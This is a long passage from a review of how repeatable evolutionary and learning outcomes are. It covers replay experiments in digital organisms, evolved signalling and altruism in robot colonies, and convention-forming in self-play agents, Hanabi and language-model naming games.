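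An earlier experiment, reported in *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators* (LaBar, Hintze and Adami, 2016), helps to explain why. Its 75 replicators, each 15 instructions long, came from a random search of a billion genomes and fell into the same two classes. The *hc* programs became better at copying themselves quickly, while the *fg* programs were more likely to evolve logic functions. The genomes could not grow, and improvements to copying used up space in the *hc* genomes that new functions would have needed. When LaBar and colleagues selected for copying speed first and then rewarded logic functions, the number of *hc* replicators that evolved any logic functions fell from 26 to 7 of 62. The *fg* replicators were hardly affected.

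In a last test, C G and colleagues put ten copies of each of the 914 eight-instruction replicators into one population and ran it 200 times. One of the three replicators that were fittest at the start founded the eventual winning line in 131 of the runs. So which replicator happens to arise first matters a great deal if replicators are so rare that the first faces no competition. If many arise together, one of the same few usually wins.

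### Replaying every generation of a run

The 50 EQU runs don't show when success became likely in any one of them. Replays could, and Ferguson and Lalejini divide the procedure into five steps:

1. Choose an outcome and a past run that produced it.
2. Save or reconstruct the population at a series of points in that run.
3. Start many replays from each point, each with a new seed.
4. Record which replays produce the outcome.
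5. Look for points between which the share of successes changes sharply, and find out what happened there.

A long run may have too many generations to replay them all. The recommended approach is to start with widely spaced generations, then fill in the gap where potentiation changed most, and repeat until the gap is small enough. This can miss a rise and fall in potentiation between two of the chosen generations.

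They demonstrated the method on a small programming problem. Given a whole number, a program must answer "small" if it is below 1,000, "large" if it is above 2,000, and give neither answer otherwise. Each run started with random programs and evolved a population of 500 for 200 generations. Unlike Avida's organisms, these programs did not copy themselves. The system tested every program on 100 cases, chose parents according to the results, and made mutated copies of them. Fitness was the percentage of cases a program passed. To count as a solution, a program also had to pass 1,000 further cases not used in selection.

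Ferguson and Lalejini wanted a rare outcome, so they kept the runs short and didn't tune the system. Three of the 1,000 runs solved the problem (0.3%, with an exact 95% interval of about 0.06% to 0.9%). In 529 runs the best program ended at exactly 75%, a local optimum, where small changes bring no improvement although better solutions exist further away.

They reran the three successful runs from their original seeds, this time saving the whole population in every generation. They then started 100 replays from each generation up to the one in which the solution appeared. Every replay ended at generation 200, like the original run.

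| Population | Generation of first solution | Largest rise in potentiation | Best fitness at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | from 1% to 40%, at generation 39 | stayed at 75% |
| B | 120 | from 5% to 62%, at generation 93 | rose from 75% to 76% |
| C | 172 | at about generation 170, together with the solution | 99% just before |

In population A, the best fitness jumped from 48% to 75% at generation 28, but potentiation, the share of replays that found the solution, hardly changed. At generation 39, potentiation rose from 1% to 40% while the best fitness stayed the same. With 100 replays from each generation, 40 successes imply a true rate between about 30% and 50%, and one success implies a rate below 6%, so the rise was real. By generation 57 almost every replay succeeded, although the original run didn't find the solution until generation 75.

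In population B, potentiation had been fluctuating between 0% and 13% when it jumped to 62%. In the same generation, the best program passed one more test case out of 100, a small sign of the potentiating event. But that gain looks trivial beside the earlier rise from 48% to 75%.

In population C, the best fitness rose past 75% to 99%, but success remained unlikely. Potentiation also fell substantially at times. Part of any fall may be due to later replays having less time. But time cannot fully explain why a 99% program was a poor sign of success, since population A had a much better chance at generation 39, when its best score was 75%. A program can pass almost every test using a method that does not extend to the last one.

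Ferguson and Lalejini then looked for the causes. The main line of descent gained two mutations at the critical point in both population B and population C. They suggest an engineered replay to separate the effects of B's two mutations, but did not run it. In population A, the main line had no mutation at generation 39, so something else in the population must have changed, perhaps which programs happened to reproduce. If a promising program existed in only one or two copies at generation 38 and left several offspring, the chance of success could rise without any new mutation in it. Engineered replays can test such explanations too, because the experimenter can change a population's diversity, its arrangement in space or the way parents are selected. Ferguson and Lalejini advise running ordinary replays alongside engineered ones as a baseline.

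### A harmful mutation that made learning likely

Ferguson and Ofria (2023), in *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*, had earlier used Avida to work out how single mutations change a lineage's prospects. Their organisms followed a path and saw a number at each point on it. One number always meant "go forward", but the numbers for "left" and "right" were set at random for each organism, so organisms could not inherit their meanings and had to learn them during their lives. Every path had a left turn before any right turn, so the best strategy was to remember the first unfamiliar number as "left" and treat the other as "right".

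Out of 200 runs, 16 ended with organisms that could do this reliably. In 140, the organisms evolved only error correction, always guessing the same turn and backing up when it was wrong. Ferguson and Ofria replayed four of the 16 successful lineages, starting with 50 replays from every fiftieth step. They then ran replays from every step of the stretch in which potentiation rose most.

In one lineage, the organisms at step 278 told left from right by checking which number was smaller. This worked only for the roughly half whose "left" number was the smaller one. At step 279, a mutation replaced this check with a test of whether two numbers were equal. The organisms lost their partial ability to learn, and their fitness fell, but the share of replays that evolved reliable learning rose by 64 percentage points. The equality test did not depend on which number was smaller, and a mutation at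 step 285 combined with it to raise fitness sharply. Reliable learning appeared at step 305, 26 steps after the harmful mutation.

The largest potentiating mutation was beneficial in one of the other three lineages and had no effect on fitness in the remaining two. Learning appeared between 8 and 91 steps after this mutation. A researcher watching these lineages evolve would have had no obvious way to identify the important mutations.

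In one lineage, the potentiating mutation seems to have brought learning closer, raising the number of pairs of further mutations that would produce it from under 800 to over 100,000. In the lineage with the harmful mutation, the number of nearby learning genotypes fell, and the mutation seems to have opened a longer route along which later steps were beneficial. Counting the solutions close to a program is therefore not a dependable substitute for replaying it.

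Potentiation also fell in some lineages. In one, it rose above 50% at step 432 but was back to 20% by step 480. The organisms at step 432 already had code that stored the number for "left", but they did not use it. As with EQU, selection preserved useful parts only while they provided a benefit, and later mutations broke up the unused code. At step 484, another mutation raised potentiation to 92%.

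### What a replay starts from

The 64-point rise is too large to be noise, because with 50 replays from each step, the standard error of a difference between two steps is at most about 10 points. Choosing the largest rise in each lineage exaggerates it somewhat. A more serious problem is that each replay began with a single organism from the lineage and gave its descendants the whole grid. In the original run, the first carrier of the harmful mutation lived among up to 3,600 organisms, many of them presumably fitter, and could easily have died without offspring.

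In *Summarizing Populations*, Escondo and Ferguson (2026) measured how much the starting sample matters. They evolved populations of 1,000 strings, each 20 bits long, on artificial landscapes with many peaks, and defined success as reaching the highest peak. They compared replays from complete saved populations with replays from various samples, running more than 176 million replays in total.

Replays founded from an ancestor of the eventual winner consistently gave estimates of potentiation that were too high, because most such ancestors were rare when they first appeared and the replay ignores the risk that they would die out. Replays founded from the most common genotype gave estimates that were too low, because they left out rare but promising variants. Random samples of the population gave estimates that were close on average, but a single sample could be far too high or too low, even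 when it included a tenth of the population.

Escondo and Ferguson conclude that the learning replays and the replays after mass extinction probably overestimated potentiation, while the citrate replays, which started from single clones, probably underestimated how much potentiation changed. The learning result is still informative about the prospects of a genotype that has already taken over the population, but the actual population's chance at step 279 was probably much lower. The replays of populations A, B and C avoid this problem because they started from complete populations.

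### Whether the findings carry over to new runs

Explaining a finished run through complete replays takes a lot of computation, even for tiny programs. A hundred replays from each generation before the solution comes to more than 36,000 for populations A, B and C together.

Nobody has yet shown that the events behind one success help to produce others. Potentiating events would need to have something in common for this to work, and studies have found little so far. The three programming runs followed three different patterns, and Ferguson and Ofria found no common feature in the mutations that mattered most in their four lineages.

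All seven histories also come from runs that succeeded. Potentiation had to reach 100% by the end of each, so the replays show when it rose but not how often a similar event is followed by failure. Ferguson and Lalejini suggest replaying some of the 529 runs that got stuck at 75%. If many of them also passed through a state like population A's at generation 39 and then lost their advantage, making such states more common would help less than it appears to from the successful runs alone.

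## Robot colonies that evolved signals and altruism

A designer who cannot repeat the events behind one successful run can still choose the conditions of selection, such as who competes with whom and how much a robot gives up by helping another. The biologist Laurent Keller and the roboticist Dario Floreano, both in Lausanne, used simulated robots to test how far these conditions determine social behaviour. They and their colleagues ran each set of conditions 20 times.

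### From genome to behaviour

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) put colonies of ten robots in an arena three metres square, with one food source and one poison source. Both glowed red, so a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper underneath, which was grey for food and black for poison. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was on food and lost one if it was on poison.

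Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light carried no direct penalty, but attracting others to the food could reduce a robot's own chance to feed, because at most eight robots could feed at once and they sometimes pushed each other away.

A neural network with ten inputs and three outputs controlled each robot. Two inputs registered food and poison, and the other eight measured the red and blue light in each quarter of the robot's view. Two outputs drove the left and right tracks, and the third operated the robot's blue light. Every input connected to every output, giving 30 connections, and the genome listed their strengths. Eight bits set each strength to one of 256 values between −1 and 1.

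The program calculated each output by multiplying every input by the strength of its connection and adding the results. The light came on if its total was above zero. Ignoring other inputs, a robot with a connection strength of 0.8 from food to light and −0.5 from poison to light would light up at food and stay dark at poison.

The first generation had random genomes and behaved at random. After ten one-minute trials, the program chose successful genomes, paired them, occasionally swapped sections between partners, and flipped each of the 240 bits with a probability of 1%, an average of 2.4 bits per genome. The new genomes controlled the next generation of robots. After 500 generations in simulation, the researchers loaded evolved genomes into real robots, which behaved the same way as the simulated ones.

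### Where honest signals evolved

Floreano and his colleagues varied two conditions. Each colony had either ten robots with identical genomes or ten unrelated robots. The program bred from either the best 20% of individual robots or all the robots in the best 20% of colonies. They ran 20 populations of 100 colonies for each of the four combinations. In control runs, the blue lights did not work.

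| Colony members | Who reproduced | Effect of the light on performance | Where robots tended to signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Best colonies | Higher | Near food in 12 runs, near poison in 8 |
| Identical | Best individuals | Higher | Near food or near poison |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Higher | Near food or near poison |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Lower | Away from food |

*The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, Mitri's 2009 doctoral thesis on these experiments, reports that the gains ranged from 7.1% to 16.7% and the loss was 4.7%. The pattern makes sense given how genomes are passed on. In a colony of identical robots, a robot that leads others to food helps copies of its own genome. When whole colonies reproduce, a robot's genome is passed on only if its colony does well, so helping is an advantage even among unrelated robots. Members of a colony were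 purely competitors only when they were unrelated and reproduced individually.

In that last treatment, robots lit up away from the food, yet in 17 of 20 populations they were still attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues called the signalling deceptive. Mitri later analysed the treatment generation by generation and came to a different view. Early robots flashed at random, and as they got better at staying near food, more of them gathered there, making the area bluer than the rest of the arena. Robots that approached blue light therefore found food sooner. This led to crowding, and selection then favoured robots that kept their lights off near food.

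After generation 52, robots were less likely to signal near food than near poison. But the robots crowded around the food still gave off enough light to make blue light worth approaching. On this interpretation, the robots were hiding information from each other rather than sending false information. This seems the better interpretation because it explains why robots continued to be attracted to blue light. However, it comes from the same laboratory, so it is not an independent replication.

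### Why the worse signal persisted

Colonies of identical robots, selected at the colony level, had the most favourable conditions for honest signalling. Of the 20 populations, 12 signalled near food and eight near poison. Robots approached blue light in all 12 of the first group and avoided it in seven of the eight in the second, so 19 populations evolved a signal with a suitable response. Which signal they evolved was much less predictable, since the exact 95% confidence interval for the proportion signalling near food runs from 36% to 81%.

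Populations that signalled near food did better, scoring 259.6 on average against 197.0 for those that signalled near poison. A robot can keep its light on while it feeds, and the light remains visible when feeding robots block the red glow of the food. Even so, no population in this treatment switched from one system to the other in the last 200 generations.

The reason is that signal and response had adapted to each other. Suppose a colony's robots signal near poison and avoid blue light. If a mutation makes them signal near food instead, they drive each other away from the food. If it makes them approach blue light while they still signal near poison, they lead each other to the poison. Either change alone lowers the colony's score, so selection removes it before the other can occur. In this network, eight connections ran from the blue-light inputs to the tracks, and a separate set controlled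 the robot's own light, so a single mutation was unlikely to reverse both behaviours.

This lock-in depended on how often the robots used the signal. In the treatment where no population switched, robots that had evolved to signal near poison lit up 82.3% of the time when they detected it, compared with 18.3% for identical robots selected individually and 24.0% for unrelated robots selected as colonies. Three populations of the identical robots selected individually and one of the unrelated robots switched to signalling near food during the last 200 generations, since robots lose less by giving up a signal they rarely use.

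A designer who wanted robots to signal near food could run evolution several times and keep the best population. If each run has a 60% chance of producing this signalling, five runs give her about a 99% chance of getting it at least once, and in this task the score would help her recognise a population that has it.

In *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations*, Wischmann, Floreano and Keller evolved 20 populations of robots for 1,000 generations on a task with food but no poison. Each colony contained 20 identical robots, which could emit blue or green light and could detect food only when they were on top of it. In all 20 populations, robots evolved to emit one colour on food. In nine of them, robots also emitted the other colour while away from food, a second signal meaning roughly "no food here".

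The 11 populations with one signal spent 19.6% of their time on food, against 16.8% for those with two. When the researchers put ten robots from one population in an arena with ten from another, the figures fell to 11.1% for the one-signal populations and 14% for the two-signal populations. Choosing by the original score would therefore have favoured the signalling system that coped worse with competitors, though the experimenters had never selected for that ability.

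The two kinds of population began to diverge within the first ten generations. Wischmann and colleagues attribute this to the order in which mutations and new combinations of genes arose and spread. But each population began with its own random genomes, so some of the difference may have been present from the start. Rerunning evolution several times from one population's saved first generation could help distinguish the two explanations.

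Signalling can also fail to start because signals and responses depend on each other. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics*, a review, notes that either one without the other may be useless or harmful, so selection can easily remove it. The Lausanne robots avoided this problem because their random flashing happened to indicate where the food was once they gathered there.

In *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, Montes-Gonzalez (2026) gave pairs of simulated robots a shared genome and rewarded them only for time spent on food. These conditions favoured signalling, but three runs in a small arena produced three different results. One pair evolved a signal that referred to the food, one left its signal on permanently, and one did not use its signal. All three performed about equally well. In a larger arena, where food was harder to find, signalling was no more common,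 but pairs that signalled food clearly outperformed pairs that searched alone.

When Montes-Gonzalez gave the robots a compass pointing to the food, they stopped using the signal, as expected if a signal evolves only when it carries information the receiver lacks. But the compass condition had only one run and the others had three, so the experiment shows which outcomes are possible but gives little evidence of how often they occur.

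### Testing Hamilton's rule

Biologists distinguish altruism from cooperation by what happens to the helper. In the definitions used in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, cooperation raises the fitness of both parties, while altruism lowers the fitness of the one who helps. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection should nevertheless favour altruism:

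rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their relatedness, which measures how much more alike they are genetically than two random members of the population. Dividing by b gives r > c/b, so altruism should spread when relatedness exceeds the ratio of cost to benefit.

Hamilton's rule is hard to test precisely in animals because nobody can measure the costs and benefits of altruism well enough. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) set the costs and benefits directly. Groups of eight small robots pushed food items to a white wall. A robot that delivered an item could either keep it and earn c points or share it, earning nothing while the other seven split b points equally. Thirty-three genes set the connections in each robot's neural network, and one of its three outputs determined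 whether the robot kept or shared the item.

The researchers varied relatedness by filling the groups with different mixtures of clones. In a group of seven clones and one outsider, for example, each clone shares its genome with six of its seven companions, and the outsider shares its genome with none. The average relatedness is (7 × 6/7 + 0)/8 = 0.75. A group made up of three sets of clones, with three, three and two members, has an average of 0.25.

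If a group has a relatedness of 0.75, a kept item earns its owner 1 point, and a shared item earns the others 4 points in total, then on average 3 of those 4 points go to robots with the sharer's genome. The sharer gives up 1 point and copies of its genome gain 3, so altruism should spread. If relatedness is instead 0.25 and a kept item earns 3 points, while a shared item still earns the others 4, the sharer gives up 3 points and copies of its genome gain only 1 on average, so selfishness should spread.

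Waibel and colleagues tested five levels of relatedness (r) with five ratios of cost to benefit (c/b). For each of the 25 combinations, they evolved 20 populations of 200 groups for 500 generations, making 500 populations in all. In the first generation, robots shared about half the items they delivered. By the end, they shared nearly all of them wherever r was greater than c/b and almost none wherever it was smaller. Mutation kept the proportion shared from reaching 100% or zero, but it came closer the further r was from c/b.

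Where r equalled c/b, sharing and keeping were equally good for a genome, and the average level of sharing stayed close to a half. Chance determined how altruistic a population became only at this threshold, where individual populations drifted in different directions. The variance between populations in their average level of sharing was 0.204 of the largest possible at the threshold, compared with 0.018 above it and 0.015 below it.

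In about 59% of tests, the effect of one mutation depended on whether the robot also carried another. Such interactions between mutations can make early mutations decisive, as they did in Lenski's bacteria, but the robot populations still reached the same level of altruism.

A likely reason is that a shared item was worth the same to the group however much the other robots shared, so each increase in sharing helped the group by itself. A signal is valuable only if others respond to it correctly, so the signalling populations could get stuck with a worse system, much as agents that learn by playing with copies of themselves settle on arbitrary conventions.

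### Whether altruism can be bred on demand

Within this experiment, a designer could breed altruism by raising relatedness above c/b. Altruism evolved in every run above that threshold, although 20 successes out of 20 are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 14% in any one combination.

In these experiments, altruism meant only the share of delivered food items that a robot gave away, which was controlled by a single output. Nobody tested whether the altruistic robots would help in other ways, such as making room for others at the wall. The robots all looked alike, started in random positions and could not remember past encounters, so they could not favour relatives or repay help. The experimenters also knew exactly how much each act lowered the giver's fitness and raised that of others, because they had written both amounts into the rule that determined which robots reproduced.

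Relatedness also mattered in a robot experiment with a different design. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, pairs of robots without memory evolved for 500 generations. Helping rose to a high level when each robot's partner was its clone. When partners were unrelated, helping ended very low in all ten runs, below the level expected by chance. The difference between relatives and strangers therefore does not depend on the Lausanne task, but the experiment tested only two levels of relatedness, so it cannot show whether helping starts to evolve at exactly the level Hamilton's rule predicts.

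Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, removed the explicit fitness score. Their simulated agents lived on a grid, ate plants, reproduced when they had enough energy and died when they ran out. They could also feed neighbours, including their own offspring. Feeding offspring did not help a parent survive, but it could help copies of the parent's genome survive.

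The researchers made life harder for infants in several ways and ran 20 seeds per setting. They estimated the benefit of being fed from how much longer fed infants lived. Parents fed more, and favoured their own offspring more, when the benefit was greater. But the benefit accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the amount of feeding (on a logarithmic scale), though some of the rest may be error in estimating the benefit. Still, a designer who can influence costs and benefits only indirectly should expect much less control than in the robot experiment.

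An experimenter may have to control more than costs and benefits. When Taylor-Davies and colleagues placed newborns at random locations instead of beside their parents, the link between benefit and feeding weakened considerably. It weakened less when they kept families together but stopped parents from recognising their own offspring. Living near relatives apparently did more to sustain altruism than recognising them.

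Other designers have written Hamilton's rule into agents instead of letting altruism evolve. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) describes learning agents with artificial genes and a reward that counts the payoffs of genetically similar agents. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, this reward favours cooperation under a condition equivalent to Hamilton's rule. In *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism* (2026), robots choose their routes using a similar condition that includes a number for the relatedness between them.

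A designer who wants altruistic robots has to get the costs and benefits right, whether she breeds the altruism or programs it. Suppose relatedness is 0.5 and helping brings a benefit of 10. If she believes the cost is 4, she will expect altruism, since 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is more than 4. If the cost is really 6, selection will favour selfishness. Running the process again would not help, because nearly every run would turn out selfish.

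## Agents that learn conventions by playing with copies of themselves

Robots from a run that evolved to signal near poison avoid blue light. If they were mixed with robots from a run that evolved to light up near food, the other robots' signals would drive them away from the food. This mismatch doesn't show up in either population's score when it is tested alone. An experimenter has to test robots from both runs together to find out whether they settled on the same convention.

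Researchers routinely rerun training with agents that learn by *self-play*, in which one learning program controls every player in a game and improves by playing with copies of itself. Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. In a purely competitive game, a strategy that a copy cannot exploit is usually hard for anyone else to exploit. In a cooperative game, an agent's strategy has to suit its partner, but in self-play the agent only practises with copies of itself.

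*Cross-play* pairs agents from separate training runs of the same method. For a two-player game, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the score of runs A and B as

cross-play(A, B) = ½ [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)]

where J is the average score and A₁ is run A's agent in the first player's seat. If the cross-play score is close to the self-play score, the reruns are interchangeable as partners. If it is much lower, each run has learned conventions that the others don't share, even when all the runs do equally well on their own.

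Cross-play tests agents from different training runs together, so twelve runs make 66 pairs. The 66 results are not independent, because each run appears in 11 pairs. In one set of eight runs that Wolski and colleagues trained, three were noticeably weak, and at least one of those three was in 18 of the 28 pairs. The researchers therefore use each run in only one pair when they calculate margins of error.

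### The lever game

The simplest case is a game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020). Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. If the players choose the same lever, they earn its value, and otherwise they earn nothing.

Suppose a lever gives r points when both players pull it. If one player pulls it with probability p, the other earns r × p points on average by pulling it. If both players start by choosing evenly among the levers, pulling any of the nine better levers earns an average of 0.1 points, and pulling the odd one earns 0.09. But random initial weights will not make the choices exactly even. If one player pulls lever 4 slightly more often than the others, lever 4 becomes the other player's best choice, and training makes that player pull it more often too. This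 raises lever 4's value to the first player, and before long both players always pull it and earn 1 point. A player who then switched alone would earn nothing.

Each run settles on one of the nine levers by chance and stays with it because each player expects the other to pull it. Another run will usually settle on a different lever. If all nine are equally likely, two agents from separate runs match with probability 9 × (1/9)² = 1/9 and earn about 0.11 on average. They would earn 0.9 if both pulled the odd lever, but self-play doesn't teach them to do so, because two agents trained together can earn 1 by matching on one of the nine.

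*Zero-shot coordination* means working with a partner one has never practiced with. Designers are allowed to agree on a training method but not on a random seed, as Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Expected Return Symmetries*. A shared seed would make the lever game trivial.

Hu and colleagues' solution, *other-play*, changes what the agent trains for. A symmetry of a game is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as any shuffling of the nine equal levers. In each training game, other-play applies a random symmetry φ to the partner's policy, and looks for the policy π that maximises

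E_φ [J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

the average score over all the relabellings. An agent that always pulls lever 4 now has a partner whose "lever 4" could be any of the nine, so it earns only 1/9. An agent that pulls the odd lever earns 0.9, because no relabelling moves that lever. In Hu and colleagues' test, with 30 seeds, other-play agents chose the odd lever both in training and with strangers. Self-play agents earned 1 point in training and failed with strangers. Making the outcome repeatable therefore cost a tenth of the score that a pair could have earned by training together.

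### Conventions in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They try to play the cards in each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points. A player can use one of eight shared tokens to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one number. The team loses one of its three lives when someone plays a wrong card, and normally scores zero if it loses all three. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), Bard, Foerster and colleagues proposed the game as a test for AI, both in self-play and with unfamiliar partners.

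Hints are scarce, so good players use them to convey more than their literal meaning. A hint that a card is green can also mean "play it now", if the partner reads it that way. The colours are interchangeable, and swapping them gives the symmetries that other-play uses.

Hu and colleagues started from the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), the best learning method for Hanabi at the time. They tested it with and without other-play, and with and without an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether each of its cards is playable. They trained twelve agents for each version, with three seeds for each of four network designs.

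| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In cross-play, where agents from different training runs are paired, no SAD agent could work with any other, even though their self-play scores were similar enough to suggest that the runs had all come out the same. One agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and another took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

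Other-play did not remove every arbitrary convention. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours does not change this convention, because it treats them all alike, but a partner still has no way to guess it. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem in a game with two levers and two rounds. Players who happen to match in the first round can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Both policies treat the levers alike, and both are optimal under other-play, but a player who repeats will never match a partner who switches.

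Agents that play well with reruns of themselves can also still play badly with people. Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club play with their best other-play agent and with a leading self-play agent, chosen for its good cross-play. The self-play agent averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in seed, but 9.15 with people. The other-play agent averaged 15.75 with people (letting teams keep their points after losing all their lives). It did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three. Each person played only one game with each agent, so the results are good evidence that the other-play agent was the better partner, but only a rough measure of the difference.

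### Fixing how agents interpret the past

Unlike other-play, off-belief learning (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) doesn't need a list of the game's symmetries. During training, an agent interprets its partner's past moves as if they came from a fixed policy, usually a random one, but assumes the partner will play sensibly from then on.

In one small game, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to guess. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, but Bob can decline to guess and earn 0.5. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, lose 5 points to remove the wall, or end the game and earn 1. In ten self-play runs, some pairs used the light to mean "cat" and others "dog". Agents paired from different runs therefore earned or lost 10 points, depending on whether their codes matched.

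An off-belief Bob treats the light as if Alice had switched it at random, so he learns nothing from it. Guessing is then worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0, so he declines to guess and takes 0.5. Signalling is therefore worth 0.5 to Alice, while ending the game is worth 1 and removing the wall is worth 10 − 5 = 5. She removes the wall, and agents from all ten runs earned 5 points when paired with each other.

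Hu and colleagues prove that every run should arrive at the same policy. The interpretation of past moves is fixed before training starts, so the value of every possible last move is fixed too. This determines the last move, which determines the value of the move before it, and so on back to the start. Equally good moves get equal probabilities, so training never has to choose one of them by chance.

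The procedure can be repeated. A level 2 agent interprets past moves as those of a level 1 agent, a level 3 agent as those of level 2, and each level adds some conventions. In Hanabi, five level 1 runs averaged 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play, with almost no conventions. Level 4 agents scored 24.10 and 23.76, a gap of about a third of a point, compared with more than 21 points for SAD. The level 4 agents use conventions, but they built them in the same steps from the same starting point, so the same conventions appeared in each run.

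The proof only covers games in which players take turns. In the lever game both players choose at once, so there are no past moves to interpret and off-belief learning is the same as self-play. Imposing an order on the moves would make every rerun produce the same policy, but that policy would earn only 0.11. The second player would assume that the first pulled a lever at random, so the nine better levers would look equally good, and both players would end up choosing among them at random.

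A low cross-play score shows that runs have different conventions but not what the conventions are. Fukushima and Puphal (2026) measure conventions directly in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*. They calculate the exact chance that a play in Hanabi will fail, given the hints and the visible cards. Players who fail less often than this must be getting information from conventions. People did no better than level 2 agents on the conventions that people and off-belief agents both use.

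### Unfamiliar partners since 2025

Specialised methods have nearly solved cross-play in Hanabi. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best now average more than 24 points, compared with 20 or more for experienced human players. Other-play also seems robust to differences in programming. Wolski and colleagues trained 176 agents with 22 versions of the code on another cooperative game, Yokai, and kept the 11 versions that played competently. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from different versions. The study tested only one game and one method, and its versions varied details of the same basic algorithm.

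*A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025), however, describes cross-play between runs as an easy substitute for playing with people or with quite different agents. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder test with human-like Hanabi partners built from records of more than 100,000 games between people.

Hayler and colleagues tested several language models that had not been trained on the cat-and-dog game. They gave the models a written description of the game and asked them to play well with unfamiliar partners. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" for the cat. In one game its partner, GPT-5.2, took "light on" to mean the dog, and each model described its own reading as the usual or natural one. Pairs of different models mostly scored well below the 5 points they could have earned by removing the wall.

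These models differ in much more than a random seed, so this experiment does not test reruns. A second experiment comes closer. In it, a model wrote a program to play both roles. Programs that the same model wrote on separate occasions also did much worse when paired with each other than when each played both roles itself.

More capable models did not reliably do better. Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the wall more than 95% of the time when they saw a dog. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 removed it in none of 100 trials at its lowest reasoning setting and in 74% at its highest, while GPT-5.6 Sol removed it in only 6% and 11%. Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy lowered its removal rate from about 75% to about 5%. It relied on a shared code that it did not apply consistently.

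Words let language models tell symmetrical options apart, which Hu's agents had no way to do. Many of the programs put the animals in alphabetical order and matched the first animal with the first setting of the light, but they differed in which setting they put first. Some put "on" before "off", so "on" meant cat. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so "off" meant cat. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). In another game, one lever was worth 1.01 points, slightly more than the rest, and a different lever had a big red arrow next to it. Gemini 3 Pro's programs always chose the lever worth more points, and Claude Opus 4.5's chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. A distinguishing feature makes the outcome repeatable only if all players use the same one.

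Hayler and colleagues propose that all designers give their agents a short written principle telling them to avoid any convention that an equivalent one could replace. With this principle, Grok 4.1 Fast's score when paired with itself in the cat-and-dog game rose from −0.75 to 5 points. It had no failures in 100 games, though the true failure rate could still be up to 3%. But in a ten-round version, where partners have time to work out a code, the principle cut Grok's score from 95.8 to 50 because it took the safe option every round.

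### Naming games in populations of language models

In a population, agents have no fixed partner, so a convention has to spread from pair to pair. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied this in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, using groups of agents that all ran on the same language model. In each round of their naming game, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list. If the letters match, both gain 100 points; otherwise, both lose 50. An agent sees the results of its last five games but isn't told that it belongs to a population.

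Most experiments used 24 agents and ten letters. With three of the four models, all agents were using the same letter by about round 15, but the oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also agreed on a letter in about the same number of rounds.

In the standard mathematical model of this game, all names are equally likely to win, as with the nine levers, but among the language models some letters won far more often than others. Ashery and colleagues tested this with two letters, Q and M, running each model 40 times. They then started populations in full agreement on one letter and added committed agents who always used the other, to see how many were needed to convert the rest.

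| Model | Runs won by M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 40 of 40 | 6 in 48 | 1 in 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 of 40 | 10 in 24 | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 5 in 24 | 5 in 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 of 40 | 16 in 24 | 11 in 24 |

None of the models showed a significant preference in an agent's first game. Llama 3 agents chose M slightly less than half the time in that game, yet M became the convention in every run. To find out how, the researchers tracked the first few choices of Llama 3.1 agents. An agent kept its letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. The agents therefore treated the letters almost equally, and their choices were still balanced overall in the second game.

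The difference appeared in the third game. An agent that had played M against Q, then switched and played Q against M, went back to M 84.8% of the time, while an agent with the opposite history went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. M's overall share rose to 56.3%. More agents then met partners who used M, matched with them and kept using it, until every agent used M.

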